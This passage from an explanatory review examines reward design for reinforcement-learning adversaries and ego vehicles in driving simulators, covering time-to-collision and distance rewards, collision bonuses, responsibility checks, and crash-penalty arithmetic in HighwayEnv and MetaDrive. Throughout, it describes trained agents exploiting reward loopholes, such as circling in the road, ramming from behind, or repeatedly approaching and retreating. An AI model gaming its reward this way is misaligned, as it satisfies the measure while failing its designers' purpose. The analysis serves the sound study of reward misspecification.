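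Apart from a rescaling of the values, the TTC reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -\ln\left(\text{TTC}/7\right) & \text{if TTC is at most 7 seconds} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where TTC is the shortest value recorded during the three seconds. If the rescaled values start at zero, a TTC of 3.5 seconds earns about 0.7 points and a TTC of 0.7 seconds earns 2.3. The distance reward has the same form, with a threshold of 10 metres. None of the three formulas includes a separate collision bonus.

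Lu and colleagues trained one DQN for each reward in each of four weather conditions, then ran every DQN 20 times on each of four roads. A run ended at the first collision. With each of the three rewards, the DQNs caused significantly more collisions than random or greedy testing did.

They recommend the TTC reward because it came first on four of their seven measures. Two of those four, short TTC and high jerk, are not collisions. On the other two, the number of collisions and the time needed to cause one, the TTC and distance rewards did not differ significantly in any weather.

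The network trained on distance did bring the ego vehicle closer to obstacles. Its average distance was shorter than that of the network trained on TTC in about 80 percent of comparisons between their runs. But it did not cause more collisions, much as the DQN on Left-Turn got closer without colliding more often. The network trained on TTC achieved shorter times to collision, but it did not cause more collisions either.

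The test may have been too easy to show a difference between the two rewards. The network trained on TTC caused a collision in 80 percent of its runs, and each run could include at most one collision. Using a driving system that was harder to crash, or counting collisions over a fixed period, might have revealed a difference.

Lu and colleagues also compared the TTC version of DeepQTest with DeepCollision. They counted a collision as unrealistic if, for example, DeepCollision had instantly turned noon into night or made a truck appear where the ego vehicle already was. The table gives the number of collision scenarios in 20 runs, with DeepQTest's number given as a range across the four weather conditions.

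| Road | DeepQTest, realistic | DeepCollision, realistic | DeepCollision, unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16–17 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 15–17 | 13 | 9 |
| 3 | 13–18 | 2 | 94 |
| 4 | 15–17 | 2 | 145 |

DeepQTest took 10.6 seconds on average to cause a realistic collision, while DeepCollision's averages for the four roads ranged from 18 to 30 seconds. All of DeepQTest's collisions were realistic by this standard because its rules forbid sudden weather changes and require new objects to appear at least 8 metres from the ego vehicle, or 10 metres for large vehicles.

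The two methods differed in more than their rewards, so these results do not establish that TTC is a better reward than collision probability. DeepQTest used camera images and lidar data as input, while DeepCollision used eight parameters and had only 52 actions. DeepCollision also let the ego vehicle keep driving after a collision, so one run could contain several collisions. On the first two roads, the number of realistic collisions did not differ significantly between the methods.

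TTC remains in use in newer systems such as AdvScene, from 2026.

### Why designers add a bonus to the distance

The measured distance may not reach zero even in a crash, as Giamattei and colleagues found in MORLOT's code. *Learning to Collide* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives this problem as the reason for adding a collision bonus.

Ding and colleagues trained a program to set up encounters between the ego vehicle and a cyclist in CARLA. The program chooses the cyclist's starting position and direction, and how near the ego vehicle must come before the cyclist sets off. Its reward is

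$$R = -d + 10\,c - 20\,p$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two, $c$ is 1 if they collide, and $p$ is 1 if the cyclist starts within 3 metres of the ego vehicle's route. Without the penalty, the program could cause collisions simply by putting the cyclist in the way. With it, such a collision scores below −10, so a near miss at 5 metres, which scores −5, is better. Like AdvScene, the program receives only one reward per encounter.

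After training, the program caused collisions more often than random choices or the hand-designed settings of a public driving competition. But the ego vehicle in these tests was a simple program that followed a given path, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work against a more capable driving system.

*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (Hao, Cui et al., 2024) adds a bonus for the same reason but gives the distance reward at every step. This reward equals the share of the initial distance that the adversary has closed. A distance of 8 metres therefore gives a reward of 0.8 per step if the cars started 40 metres apart, but only 0.2 if they started 10 metres apart, although the danger is the same.

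Hao and colleagues give the adversary a bonus of 1 point for hitting the ego vehicle. If a collision ends the episode, an adversary that started 40 metres away earns more from two steps at 8 metres than from the bonus. With their discount factor of 0.99, staying at 8 metres indefinitely is worth 80 points. They also reward the adversary for driving like a human, and they report a 44 percent gain in efficiency over their baseline at generating realistic dangerous scenarios. A reward that makes staying close more valuable than colliding can therefore still produce useful tests, at least in combination with other terms.

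### What the alternatives leave open

A time-to-collision (TTC) reward gives no points for driving alongside the ego vehicle, but an adversary can still collect it without a crash. The adversary could brake sharply in front of the ego vehicle, wait for it to slow down, and pull away. Under DeepQTest's formula, it gets the full 2.3 points even if the TTC drops to 0.7 seconds only for an instant, and it can repeat the manoeuvre as long as the ego vehicle keeps braking in time. A tester learns more from these near misses than from steady following, but a high score would still not mean that the driving system had failed.

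A safe-distance reward has a similar weakness, because a car can stay closer than the safe distance for a long time if neither driver brakes. Any of these measures may track collisions well in ordinary driving but stop doing so once an adversary optimises it. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking describes this problem.

Even a better measure of present danger does not always lead towards a collision. On Left-Turn, the vehicle in front had to drive straight into an obstacle and stop there. As long as it moved faster than the ego vehicle, its TTC would have been infinite. Once it had stopped, the TTC would have fallen quickly as the ego vehicle approached. A TTC reward would have favoured the right outcome only after the steering decisions that led to it, so the adversary would still have had to learn to connect those decisions with the later reward.

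The planned crash that Ul Haq and colleagues describe requires the vehicle in front to speed up before it brakes. Speeding up increases the distance and can make the TTC infinite, so both the distance and TTC rewards discourage it. An accurate collision probability could rise at that step because it would account for the later braking.

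## What other unintended behaviour have such rewards produced in driving simulations?

Adversaries trained with rewards for closeness and collisions have also blocked the ego vehicle's path and caused crashes that revealed no fault in the ego vehicle. These crashes are more common than blocking, and several recent testing methods are designed to prevent them.

### Circling in the road

Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, trained two cars against each other in CARLA. The ego vehicle had to drive a 1.4-kilometre route without crashing. The adversary started some distance ahead, facing the ego vehicle, and had to hit it as hard as possible. The adversary earned reward for speed, closeness to the ego vehicle and hitting it, and lost reward for hitting anything else.

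With only these reward terms, the adversary learned to circle in the road at top speed, which blocked the ego vehicle's route. Gupta and colleagues then added a reward for driving towards the ego vehicle's starting point, and penalties for straying far from the route there and for steering sharply. The final adversary hit the ego vehicle in 22 to 34 percent of trials, depending on which version of the ego vehicle it faced.

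The circling adversary probably still caused many crashes, unlike the DQN on Left-Turn. Gupta and colleagues expected circling to produce a "high hit rate" and objected to it because the training data would lack variety. They do not report how often the adversary hit the ego vehicle, so their result is not evidence that a closeness reward reduces collisions.

The speed reward, as printed in the paper, is proportional to the speed multiplied by (cos θ − sin θ), where θ is the angle between the car's direction and the lane. This averages zero over a full circle at constant speed, so the benefit of circling must have come from the rewards for closeness and collisions. Gupta and colleagues also tried a simpler speed reward for the ego vehicle that ignored direction. If the circling adversary trained on that version, driving at top speed would have earned the full speed reward throughout the circle.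 The paper does not give the sizes of the rewards, so we can't calculate whether a direct crash would have earned a higher reward than circling.

The final adversary seems to have been a useful training partner despite its modest hit rate. In traffic with 50 other cars, the ego vehicle that trained longest against it covered 95 percent of its route in 61 percent of trials, compared with 23 percent for the version that had trained alone. Some of this gain may reflect the extra training.

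### Pedestrians who walk into cars

Adaptive stress testing searches for a system's most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. An adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and added errors to the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. Its reward penalised improbable actions and, if a run ended without a collision, the remaining distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

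In two of the three scenarios, the adversary caused a collision by moving a pedestrian into the road and towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian and note that these crashes do not help engineers improve the car. In the third scenario, a pedestrian crossed the road at a nearly constant speed and in a nearly straight line. The car ignored people until they were in the road, so it had very little time to brake. This was a real fault in the car, and Koren and colleagues suggest extending its detection range beyond the kerb.

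The adversary's objective did not distinguish between these cases, because any collision counted as a success. Koren and colleagues proposed counting only collisions the car was responsible for, but that required a formal definition of responsibility.

### Adding responsibility to the reward

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) took its definition of a proper response from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules. The rules specify a safe distance in each direction and how a road user must respond when both distances become too short. A car that brakes hard enough has responded properly even if a pedestrian then walks into it. Under the new reward, a collision counted as a success only if the car's response had been improper for more than a chosen share of the run.

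Corso and colleagues trained one adversary on the original reward and one on the new reward, and sampled 1,000 action sequences from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. With the new one, every collision involved some improper behaviour by the car, which in most cases made up more than a quarter of the run.

The new reward was also meant to guide the adversary in runs without a successful collision, by favouring those with more improper behaviour. The printed formula instead gives a larger penalty as the share of improper steps grows, which is probably a misprint, given the results.

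Even when the car breaks the rules, a crash may not be the driving system's fault. In the example from Corso and colleagues, the car did not stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise that the adversary controlled. Under the rules, the car is responsible, but a careful driver with the same false measurements might also have failed to stop. Such a crash is informative only if such sensor errors are realistic.

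In a separate experiment, Corso and colleagues rewarded the adversary for finding failures that differed from earlier ones. The scene had two cars and two pedestrians, and a failure occurred when two of them came within half a metre of each other along one of the measured directions. The table classifies the 25 failures that each version returned.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the reward for variety |
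|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian too close, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and pedestrian too close, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Two cars too close | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 cases with the original reward, the front car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then approached the car. The reward for variety uncovered other failures even though it did not account for blame, but the pedestrian was still at fault in most failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

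### Ramming from behind

An adversary that drives a car can cause equally uninformative crashes. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) compared two driving systems in the racing simulator TORCS. At each step, their adversary lost points equal to its distance from the ego vehicle and gained 200 if the two cars were in a collision. It took an average of 22 seconds to hit one system and 51 seconds to hit the other, so Behzadan and Munir concluded that the second was more resilient.

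Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, point out that in the published examples the adversary approached the ego vehicle from behind at high speed. The ego vehicle could hardly have avoided such a crash, and on a real road the adversary would be at fault. If most crashes were like this, the time to collision may partly measure how long the adversary took to catch up.

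The adversary may also have learned to keep hitting the ego vehicle. Behzadan and Munir report returns of 13,900 and 15,400 points for the two systems. Their formula awards at most 200 points per step, so the lower return requires at least 70 steps with a collision. The episodes cannot have ended at the first contact, unless the code used a different formula.

Kuutti and colleagues make a similar criticism of Koren and colleagues' stress tests, where the pedestrian was to blame for most of the collisions. They also object that the adversary manipulated the ego vehicle's observations. Corso and colleagues had already published their responsibility reward, but Kuutti and colleagues instead restricted what the adversary could do. Their adversary drove the vehicle in front on a straight highway, within fixed limits on speed and acceleration, and could not alter the ego vehicle's measurements.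 Any collision meant that the ego vehicle had run into the car ahead.

The reward at each step was one divided by the headway, the time the ego vehicle would need to cover the gap at its current speed, and was capped at 100 points. There was no separate collision bonus, but the headway falls to zero in a collision, so a crash earned the maximum reward and ended the episode.

Both ego vehicles aimed for a headway of two seconds, which earned the adversary 0.5 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Kuutti and colleagues used, holding that headway forever is worth 50 points, half as much as an immediate crash. The adversary also had little chance of holding a much shorter headway, because a working ego vehicle would drop back. Without discounting, staying close could have been more attractive than colliding, since a two-second headway earns 3,750 points over a full five-minute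 episode of 7,500 steps.

Kuutti and colleagues tested two neural networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. In 50,000 training episodes against each, the adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the reinforcement learning network. Neither had crashed in ten hours of hand-designed tests, in which the imitation network had kept the larger minimum gap and looked safer.

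Many of these collisions point to a specific fault. The imitation network kept accelerating whenever the headway was above two seconds, even if the car ahead was already braking. The adversary learned to make the ego vehicle accelerate towards it, and then braked as hard as its limits allowed. Kuutti and colleagues did not include a random baseline. However, the first collision with the imitation network came after an average of 245 to 1,031 episodes, depending on the speed limits, so the adversary seldom caused one while it was largely untrained.

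### An adversary that also has to drive well

Doreste and colleagues, whose trained DQN caused collisions in 95 percent of test episodes, also put the adversary in front of the ego vehicle. Their episodes ended when the ego vehicle overtook it, so the adversary could never ram from behind. They rewarded the adversary for driving well to discourage reckless manoeuvres.

The driving reward was up to 1 point per step, for travelling at the top speed of 30 metres per second in the right-hand lane. The adversary received a second reward at each step, which with the published constants is

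$$r = \begin{cases} -\Delta v - 0.01 & \text{if the adversary is at least as fast as the ego vehicle} \\ -|\Delta u|/3 & \text{if their sideways speeds differ} \\ 1/(1+d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the adversary's forward speed minus the ego vehicle's, $\Delta u$ is the difference in their sideways speeds, and $d$ is the distance between them. The first line penalises the adversary for pulling away, and the second mildly discourages lane changes. The printed condition for the first line covers only a faster adversary, but Doreste and colleagues explain that the constant 0.01 is there to penalise equal speeds too.

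A collision earned a bonus of one tenth of the driving reward collected in the episode, plus a tenth of the second reward if that had been positive at every step. The bonus was therefore small, and larger for a late crash than an early one.

Doreste and colleagues trained ten adversaries and tested each in ten batches of 2,000 episodes. Collision rates ranged from 90 to 100 percent, compared with 38 to 41 percent for random actions. In some crashes, both cars changed lanes at the same moment and the ego vehicle did not react in time. In others, the adversary moved into the lane of the ego vehicle, which could not slow down quickly enough.

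These crashes typically came after about three steps, although the formula gives a far higher return for not crashing. The table shows the adversary's undiscounted return if both cars drive at top speed in the right-hand lane for all 30 steps, and the highest undiscounted return it could get by crashing in the third step.

| | 30 steps without contact | Crash in the third step |
|---|---|---|
| Driving reward | 30 | At most 3 |
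| Reward for closeness and relative speed | −0.3 | At most 3 |
| Collision bonus | 0 | At most 0.6 |
| Return | 29.7 | At most 6.6 |

The upper limit for the crash is generous, because the adversary has to slow down to cause it and the cars' centres are still several metres apart at contact. Discounting reduces the difference, but even at this limit, the crash is worth more only if the discount factor is below about 0.82. Doreste and colleagues define the return without discounting and do not state which discount factor the DQN used.

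The adversary is unlikely to have crashed early because it failed to discover the long drive. It started training with a copy of the ego vehicle's network, which already drove fast and rarely crashed, and then moved away from that behaviour. The penalty for pulling away is a more plausible cause. If the speed difference enters the formula in metres per second, an adversary 5 metres per second faster than the ego vehicle loses 5.01 points in a single step. The cars started at random speeds, so the adversary may have learned to slow down to avoid such losses, and the accelerating ego vehicle then ran into it. But matching the ego vehicle's speed would have avoided the penalty almost as well and earned far more, so the formula still does not explain the early crashes.

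The bonus here was less than a point for a typical crash, compared with a million points in MORLOT, yet the adversary crashed nearly every time. The size of the bonus is evidently a poor guide to what an adversary will learn.

### Were those crashes avoidable?

Doreste and colleagues designed the driving reward to minimise unavoidable crashes, but did not check how many crashes were avoidable. They state that the cars started 0.5 to 2 metres apart. If this is the gap between the bumpers, a sudden lane change or hard braking by the adversary in the first few seconds would have left the ego vehicle very little room. The formula used in Dynasto gives a safe distance of 10 metres between the centres of two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, or 5 metres between their bumpers.

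Doreste and colleagues' next experiment suggests that the ego vehicle could nevertheless have avoided the crashes. They resumed its training in ten separate runs against the most successful adversary, which no longer learned, and none of the ten retrained vehicles crashed in testing.

The ego vehicles achieved this by dropping to the minimum speed of 20 metres per second. The adversary could not go any slower either, so the gap stopped shrinking once both cars were at the minimum. This defence works against this adversary in this simulator, but on a real road the car in front could brake to a stop, so the retrained ego vehicles may not have learned to respond to a braking car in general. Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that driving slowly for no reason could count as poor driving, and suggest a smaller collision penalty for the ego vehicle if such aggressive behaviour is unlikely in practice.

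### Paying only for valid failures

For Dynasto, Humeniuk and colleagues reused the training approach for the ego vehicles but started the adversary 32 to 80 metres ahead. After each collision, a program checks the recording against three rules and gives the bonus only if the collision is valid. A collision is invalid if the adversary cut in too closely, braked in front of the ego vehicle inside the safe distance, or accelerated behind it in the same lane. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they had labelled by hand.

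The rules apply to the whole recording up to the collision. If the adversary brakes too close to the ego vehicle early on without causing a crash, a later crash still counts as invalid, even if the ego vehicle alone caused it. The program may therefore discard some real faults.

Dynasto first trains a DQN adversary, then replays the adversary's successful action sequences from new starting positions, speeds and lanes chosen by an evolutionary search. During the replays, the ego vehicle still reacts, but the adversary follows its recorded actions.

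With the same budget of 4,000 test runs, Dynasto found 60 to 70 percent more distinct valid failures than an adversary trained by reinforcement learning alone. This gain comes from the search over starting conditions, because both used the same reward, with a bonus only for valid failures. The adversary trained by reinforcement learning alone in turn found more valid failures than Doreste and colleagues' adversary, which earned its bonus for any collision. Humeniuk and colleagues attribute this second difference to the validity rules, but the two rewards also differed in other ways, such as Doreste and colleagues' reward for driving well.

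Humeniuk and colleagues do not report how many invalid crashes any of the methods caused. An adversary could find more valid failures just by crashing more often, without raising the share of crashes that are valid. The results therefore show that the method finds more valid failures, but not whether it reduced the ramming and unsafe cut-ins that the rules were meant to discourage.

The valid failures reveal recognisable faults. Dynasto found roughly 200 distinct failures for each of two ego vehicles and sorted them into about 12 patterns. In some, the ego vehicle did not brake for a slowing car, and in others it changed lanes with too little room. In another, it copied the adversary's lane change too closely and hit the adversary from the side.

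### Rewards written by a language model

A reward that includes a test for blame can still produce mostly uninformative crashes. In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write reward functions for particular types of accident. They generated six candidates for each type, trained adversaries on all six, and had a human evaluator choose the best reward after watching videos of the results.

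In one test, three adversaries had to make the ego vehicle cause a crash while it was changing to the left lane. The chosen reward checked whether the ego vehicle was making this manoeuvre and was at fault, and it limited the adversaries' steering and acceleration. But 62 percent of the recorded runs after training ended in what Qiu and colleagues call ineffective accidents, for which the ego vehicle was not responsible. About 37 percent ended in the intended type of accident.

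Qiu and colleagues then trained a second model to score recordings of the intended accidents higher than recordings of other accidents, added its score to the reward, and retrained the adversaries. The ego vehicle now caused the intended accident in 89 percent of runs. An older method with a hand-written reward had reached 58 percent in the same setting, which was better than the language model's reward alone.

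The improvement was much smaller on roundabouts, where the full method's success rates ranged from 0 to 24 percent across ego vehicles and accident types, and the older method sometimes did better. Qiu and colleagues also defined blame by their own written criteria, so the 89 percent figure depends on how well those criteria identify real faults.

### Replacing the ego vehicle with a careful driver

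Another way to assess blame is to replay the crash with a different driver in the ego vehicle. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for its testing method, CARS. The adversary repeats its recorded movements, while a model of a careful and competent driver controls the ego vehicle's braking. If the model avoids the collision, the ego vehicle should have avoided it too.

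The main reference driver follows a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, reacting after 0.75 seconds and braking at up to 6 metres per second squared. Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with a Japanese driver model and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rules that Corso and colleagues had used. The table gives the share of each method's crashes that the reference driver avoided. The last column gives the average share of time steps in which the adversary's acceleration, or its rate of change, exceeded a plausible limit.

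| Method | UN reference driver | Japanese driver model | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Implausible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS with a simpler motion model | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

The first three methods generate crashes without testing for responsibility, and the UN reference driver would have crashed in most cases for all three. SafeSim's figures are imprecise because they are based on only about 29 crashes.

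Xiao and colleagues describe CARS as optimising for crashes that are the ego vehicle's fault, but fault is not part of the reward in their paper. The reward function rewards the adversary for approaching the ego vehicle and for any collision, and subtracts a small amount for each step. They use the reference driver only afterwards, to judge the crashes. CARS first learns to imitate movements recorded in real traffic, and the simpler motion model in the table differs from the full version only in how many alternative movements it can represent. This difference alone nearly doubled the share of avoidable crashes. Realistic movement can therefore greatly affect blame, even when it is not part of the reward.

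The reward also contains a possible loophole, though Xiao and colleagues report no sign that the adversary used it. One term rewards the adversary for the share of the forward distance it closes during a short window, and caps the penalty for moving away at 0.5 points. Closing the distance from 10 metres to 2 earns 0.8 points, while returning to 10 metres within one window loses only 0.5. Ignoring the other terms, an adversary could gain points by repeatedly approaching and retreating.

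The replay is limited because its reference driver can brake but not steer, so a crash that only steering would have prevented counts as unavoidable. This matters most where cars approach from the side, and on roundabouts the share of crashes counted as avoidable fell to 57.5 percent. In 73.8 percent of crashes on the original city streets, all three reference drivers avoided the collision, and in 2.2 percent none did. In the remaining 24 percent, whether the ego vehicle was at fault depends on which of these careful drivers it is compared with.

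## What happens when the collision is a penalty for the driver being trained?

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train the ego vehicle, with a reward that is roughly the reverse of the adversary's. The car gains a little at every step for speed or progress and loses points in the rare case that it crashes. If the penalty is too small, driving fast and crashing now and then gives the highest return, but if it is too large, the car may learn to creep along or not move at all. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) found in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that published rewards tend to penalize crashes too lightly. Of the nine rewards they could evaluate, seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked.

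### The crash risk at which fast driving stops paying

HighwayEnv, the highway simulator that Dynasto uses, has a reward of this kind by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the car earns up to 0.4 points per step for speed, rising from 0 at 20 metres per second to the full amount at 30, and up to another 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. A crash subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. The car makes one decision per second.

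Suppose the car stays in the right-hand lane, the discount factor is 0.99, and there is no time limit. The car earns 0.5 points per second at 30 metres per second and 0.1 at 20. Suppose also that driving at the lower speed never leads to a crash, while driving at the higher speed leads to one with probability $p$ each second. Driving slowly forever is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points.

If the slow car speeds up for one second and then slows down again, it gains 0.4 points. With probability $p$, however, it crashes. It then pays the penalty of 1 point and also loses all the slow driving it would have done from the next second on, which is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points. The gain equals the expected loss when

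$$0.4 = p\,(1 + 9.9), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{0.4}{10.9} \approx 0.0367$$

As long as the risk of a crash is below about 3.7 percent per second, each extra second of fast driving increases the expected reward, so the best policy is to drive fast all the time. At 3.7 percent, the car would crash every 27 seconds on average, or about every 820 metres.

For a fast reward $f$, a slow reward $s$ and a crash penalty $C$, the break-even risk is

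$$p^* = \frac{f - s}{C + \dfrac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma}}$$

If slow driving also carries some risk, the formula gives roughly the *extra* risk at which fast driving stops paying.

The penalty makes up only 1 of the 10.9 points lost in a crash. Doubling it lowers the break-even risk to 3.4 percent, and removing it raises the break-even risk to only 4.0 percent. The discount factor has a much larger effect. At 0.9, the slow driving that a crash prevents is worth only 0.9 points, and fast driving scores higher than slow driving up to a crash risk of 21 percent, or about one crash every five seconds.

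### Why rescaling the rewards changes the answer

By default, HighwayEnv also rescales each step's reward to lie between 0 and 1. It adds 1 to the reward and divides by 1.5, so −1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1. The table repeats the calculation with the rescaled values.

| | Original rewards | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One second of fast driving | 0.5 | 1 |
| One second of slow driving | 0.1 | 0.733 |
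| One second of fast driving that ends in a crash | −0.5 | 0.333 |
| Gain from driving fast for one second | 0.4 | 0.267 |
| Immediate cost of a crash | 1 | 0.667 |
| Value of the slow driving lost after a crash | 9.9 | 72.6 |
| Break-even crash risk per second | 3.67% | 0.364% |
| Average time between crashes at that risk | 27 seconds | 275 seconds |

Dividing by 1.5 shrinks every amount equally, so it does not affect the break-even risk. The whole change comes from the added point, which the car receives every second until it crashes, whether it drives fast or slowly. A crash therefore loses the car many extra points, and the value of the lost driving grows more than sevenfold. On the original scale, a designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 1 to 100 to get the same break-even risk.

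Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, the documentation page that explains the rescaling, justifies it partly by saying that scaling and shifting rewards don't change the best policy. But shifting can change the best policy in HighwayEnv, because a crash ends the episode. The page also gives a sounder reason, which is that negative rewards could lead an agent to crash early.

If the car could drive on after a crash, it would lose only the penalty. The break-even risk would be 0.4/1, or 40 percent per second, with or without rescaling. Designers make different choices about this in self-play, a training method in which many copies of the same policy drive among each other:

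- Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, let a car continue after a crash, so it can incur several penalties in one episode.
- In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that crashes has to stand still from then on and becomes an obstacle for the others.
- Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw the weight of the crash penalty at random between 0 and 1, and a crash with another vehicle ends the drive only if the weight is at least 0.5. They also make the penalty grow with speed, so at 30 metres per second it is four times as large as at a standstill.

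Under the rule Sisask et al. use, a car with a weight of 0.51 can lose far more from a crash than one with a weight of 0.49, although the penalties are almost the same.

### MetaDrive's rule for the last step

The Farama Foundation's source code for HighwayEnv adds the reward terms together even in the second of the crash. The car therefore loses a net 0.5 points for a crash at full speed in the right-hand lane and 0.9 for a crash at 20 metres per second.

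MetaDrive, another driving simulator, avoids this. According to its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the car by default earns 1 point per metre of progress along its lane and up to 0.1 points per step for speed. It gets 10 points for arriving and loses 5 for crashing or leaving the road. When one of these events ends the episode, the terminal reward replaces the dense rewards of that step. (The documentation's introduction describes the terminal reward as an addition, but the code replaces the earlier value.) A crash therefore scores −5 at any speed, and the car earns nothing for the last few metres before impact.

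The rule barely changes the break-even risk when most of what the driver loses by crashing is future reward. With HighwayEnv's original weights, the rule would lower that risk from 3.67 to 3.51 percent per second. It also doesn't change the rewards from earlier steps, so a MetaDrive car that covers 500 metres and then crashes has still earned at least 495 points, while a parked car has earned none.

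### Eight checks for a reward

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. They devised eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward without training anything. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

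| Check | Sign of trouble | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, and none of the eight examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Mismatched preferences | The worse of two drives has the higher return | Seven of nine rewards favour a crash halfway over staying parked |
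| Undesired risk tolerance | Driving pays at a crash rate that people would not accept | All nine rewards are laxer than the standard of a drunk teenage driver |
| Learnable loophole | The trained car shows a bad habit that the reward encourages | A racing car kept to the middle of the track, which was not the fastest line |
| Missing attribute | The reward omits an outcome that matters | Example: passenger comfort |
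| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | Example: a crash penalty and a charge for repairs |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well | All eight research teams that described their process had done this |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length | Nine of the ten publications examined in detail |

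The second check can expose an obvious error with little arithmetic. Knox and colleagues applied it to the reward in the paper that introduced CARLA. That reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage and 2 points for leaving the lane completely. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, and a parked car earns 0.

### How many crashes make driving worse than staying parked?

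The risk-tolerance check compares driving with not driving, whereas the HighwayEnv calculation compares fast driving with slow driving. It uses three returns, all without discounting: $G_{\text{success}}$ for a completed drive, $G_{\text{crash}}$ for a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and $G_{\text{parked}}$ for a car that never moves. If a drive succeeds with probability $q$, driving and staying parked are worth the same when

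$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

There are then $q/(1-q)$ successful drives for each crash. Adding the half-finished drive and multiplying by the route length gives the break-even distance per crash.

Only two of the nine rewards score a crash lower than staying parked, so only they have a break-even distance. The stricter one comes from *LeTS-Drive*, in which a car drives slowly through a crowd. Knox and colleagues assume a route of 40 metres. A successful drive scores about −31, because the car loses a little at every step, and standing still until time runs out scores −120. A crash halfway scores about −2,342. (Their appendix prints −516, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty, but their final result matches −2,342.) Driving and standing still have the same expected score when 96.2 percent of drives succeed, which is about 25 successful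 drives per crash, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

The other reward, for crossing a junction, breaks even at one crash every 110 metres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per police-reported crash, the shortest distance of any age group, and divided it by 37 to estimate the distance for drunk drivers of that age. Even the LeTS-Drive reward makes driving worthwhile at a crash rate 2,000 times that of these drunk teenagers. Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards do not apply to one of the nine rewards, which was for a racing video game.

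HighwayEnv's rewards break even at a far higher crash rate than that of human drivers. The break-even point is one crash per 0.8 kilometres, or one per 8.2 kilometres with rescaling. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. With the original rewards, a designer who changed only the penalty would have to set it at about 10.7 million points to move the break-even point to 800,000 kilometres. The car gains 0.4 points for each second of fast driving. Such a penalty would be as rare and extreme as MORLOT's collision bonus, and could cause the same training difficulties.

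A lenient reward does not necessarily produce a reckless driver, because the break-even rate is only the highest collision rate at which driving scores at least as well as standing still. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their cars 1 point for reaching a goal and took away 0.75 for a collision. A car that hits another one and then reaches its goal still gets 0.25 points, more than it would for standing still. Yet after training, only 0.44 percent of the cars in an average unseen scene collided. The reward has no term for speed, so a car loses nothing by driving carefully as long as it reaches its goal within the scene's nine seconds. The collision rate is still far worse than that of human drivers, since it amounts to at least one crash for every 34 minutes of driving.

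### When the car barely moves

Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to heavy penalties. A car drives badly early in training, so under a heavy penalty the algorithm may correctly learn that not driving at all earns more reward than driving. A car that stands still gets no practice, so its driving never improves enough to be worth the risk.

The break-even formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an untrained car in HighwayEnv has a 10 percent chance of crashing in each second at full speed. This is well above the break-even risk of 3.7 percent, so the car is right to slow down at its current skill level. But if it then rarely drives fast, it may not discover that practice could reduce the risk to 1 percent, which would make driving fast the better choice. A larger penalty lowers the break-even risk, so the car needs more skill before driving fast is the better choice.

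Knox and colleagues think designers can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves.

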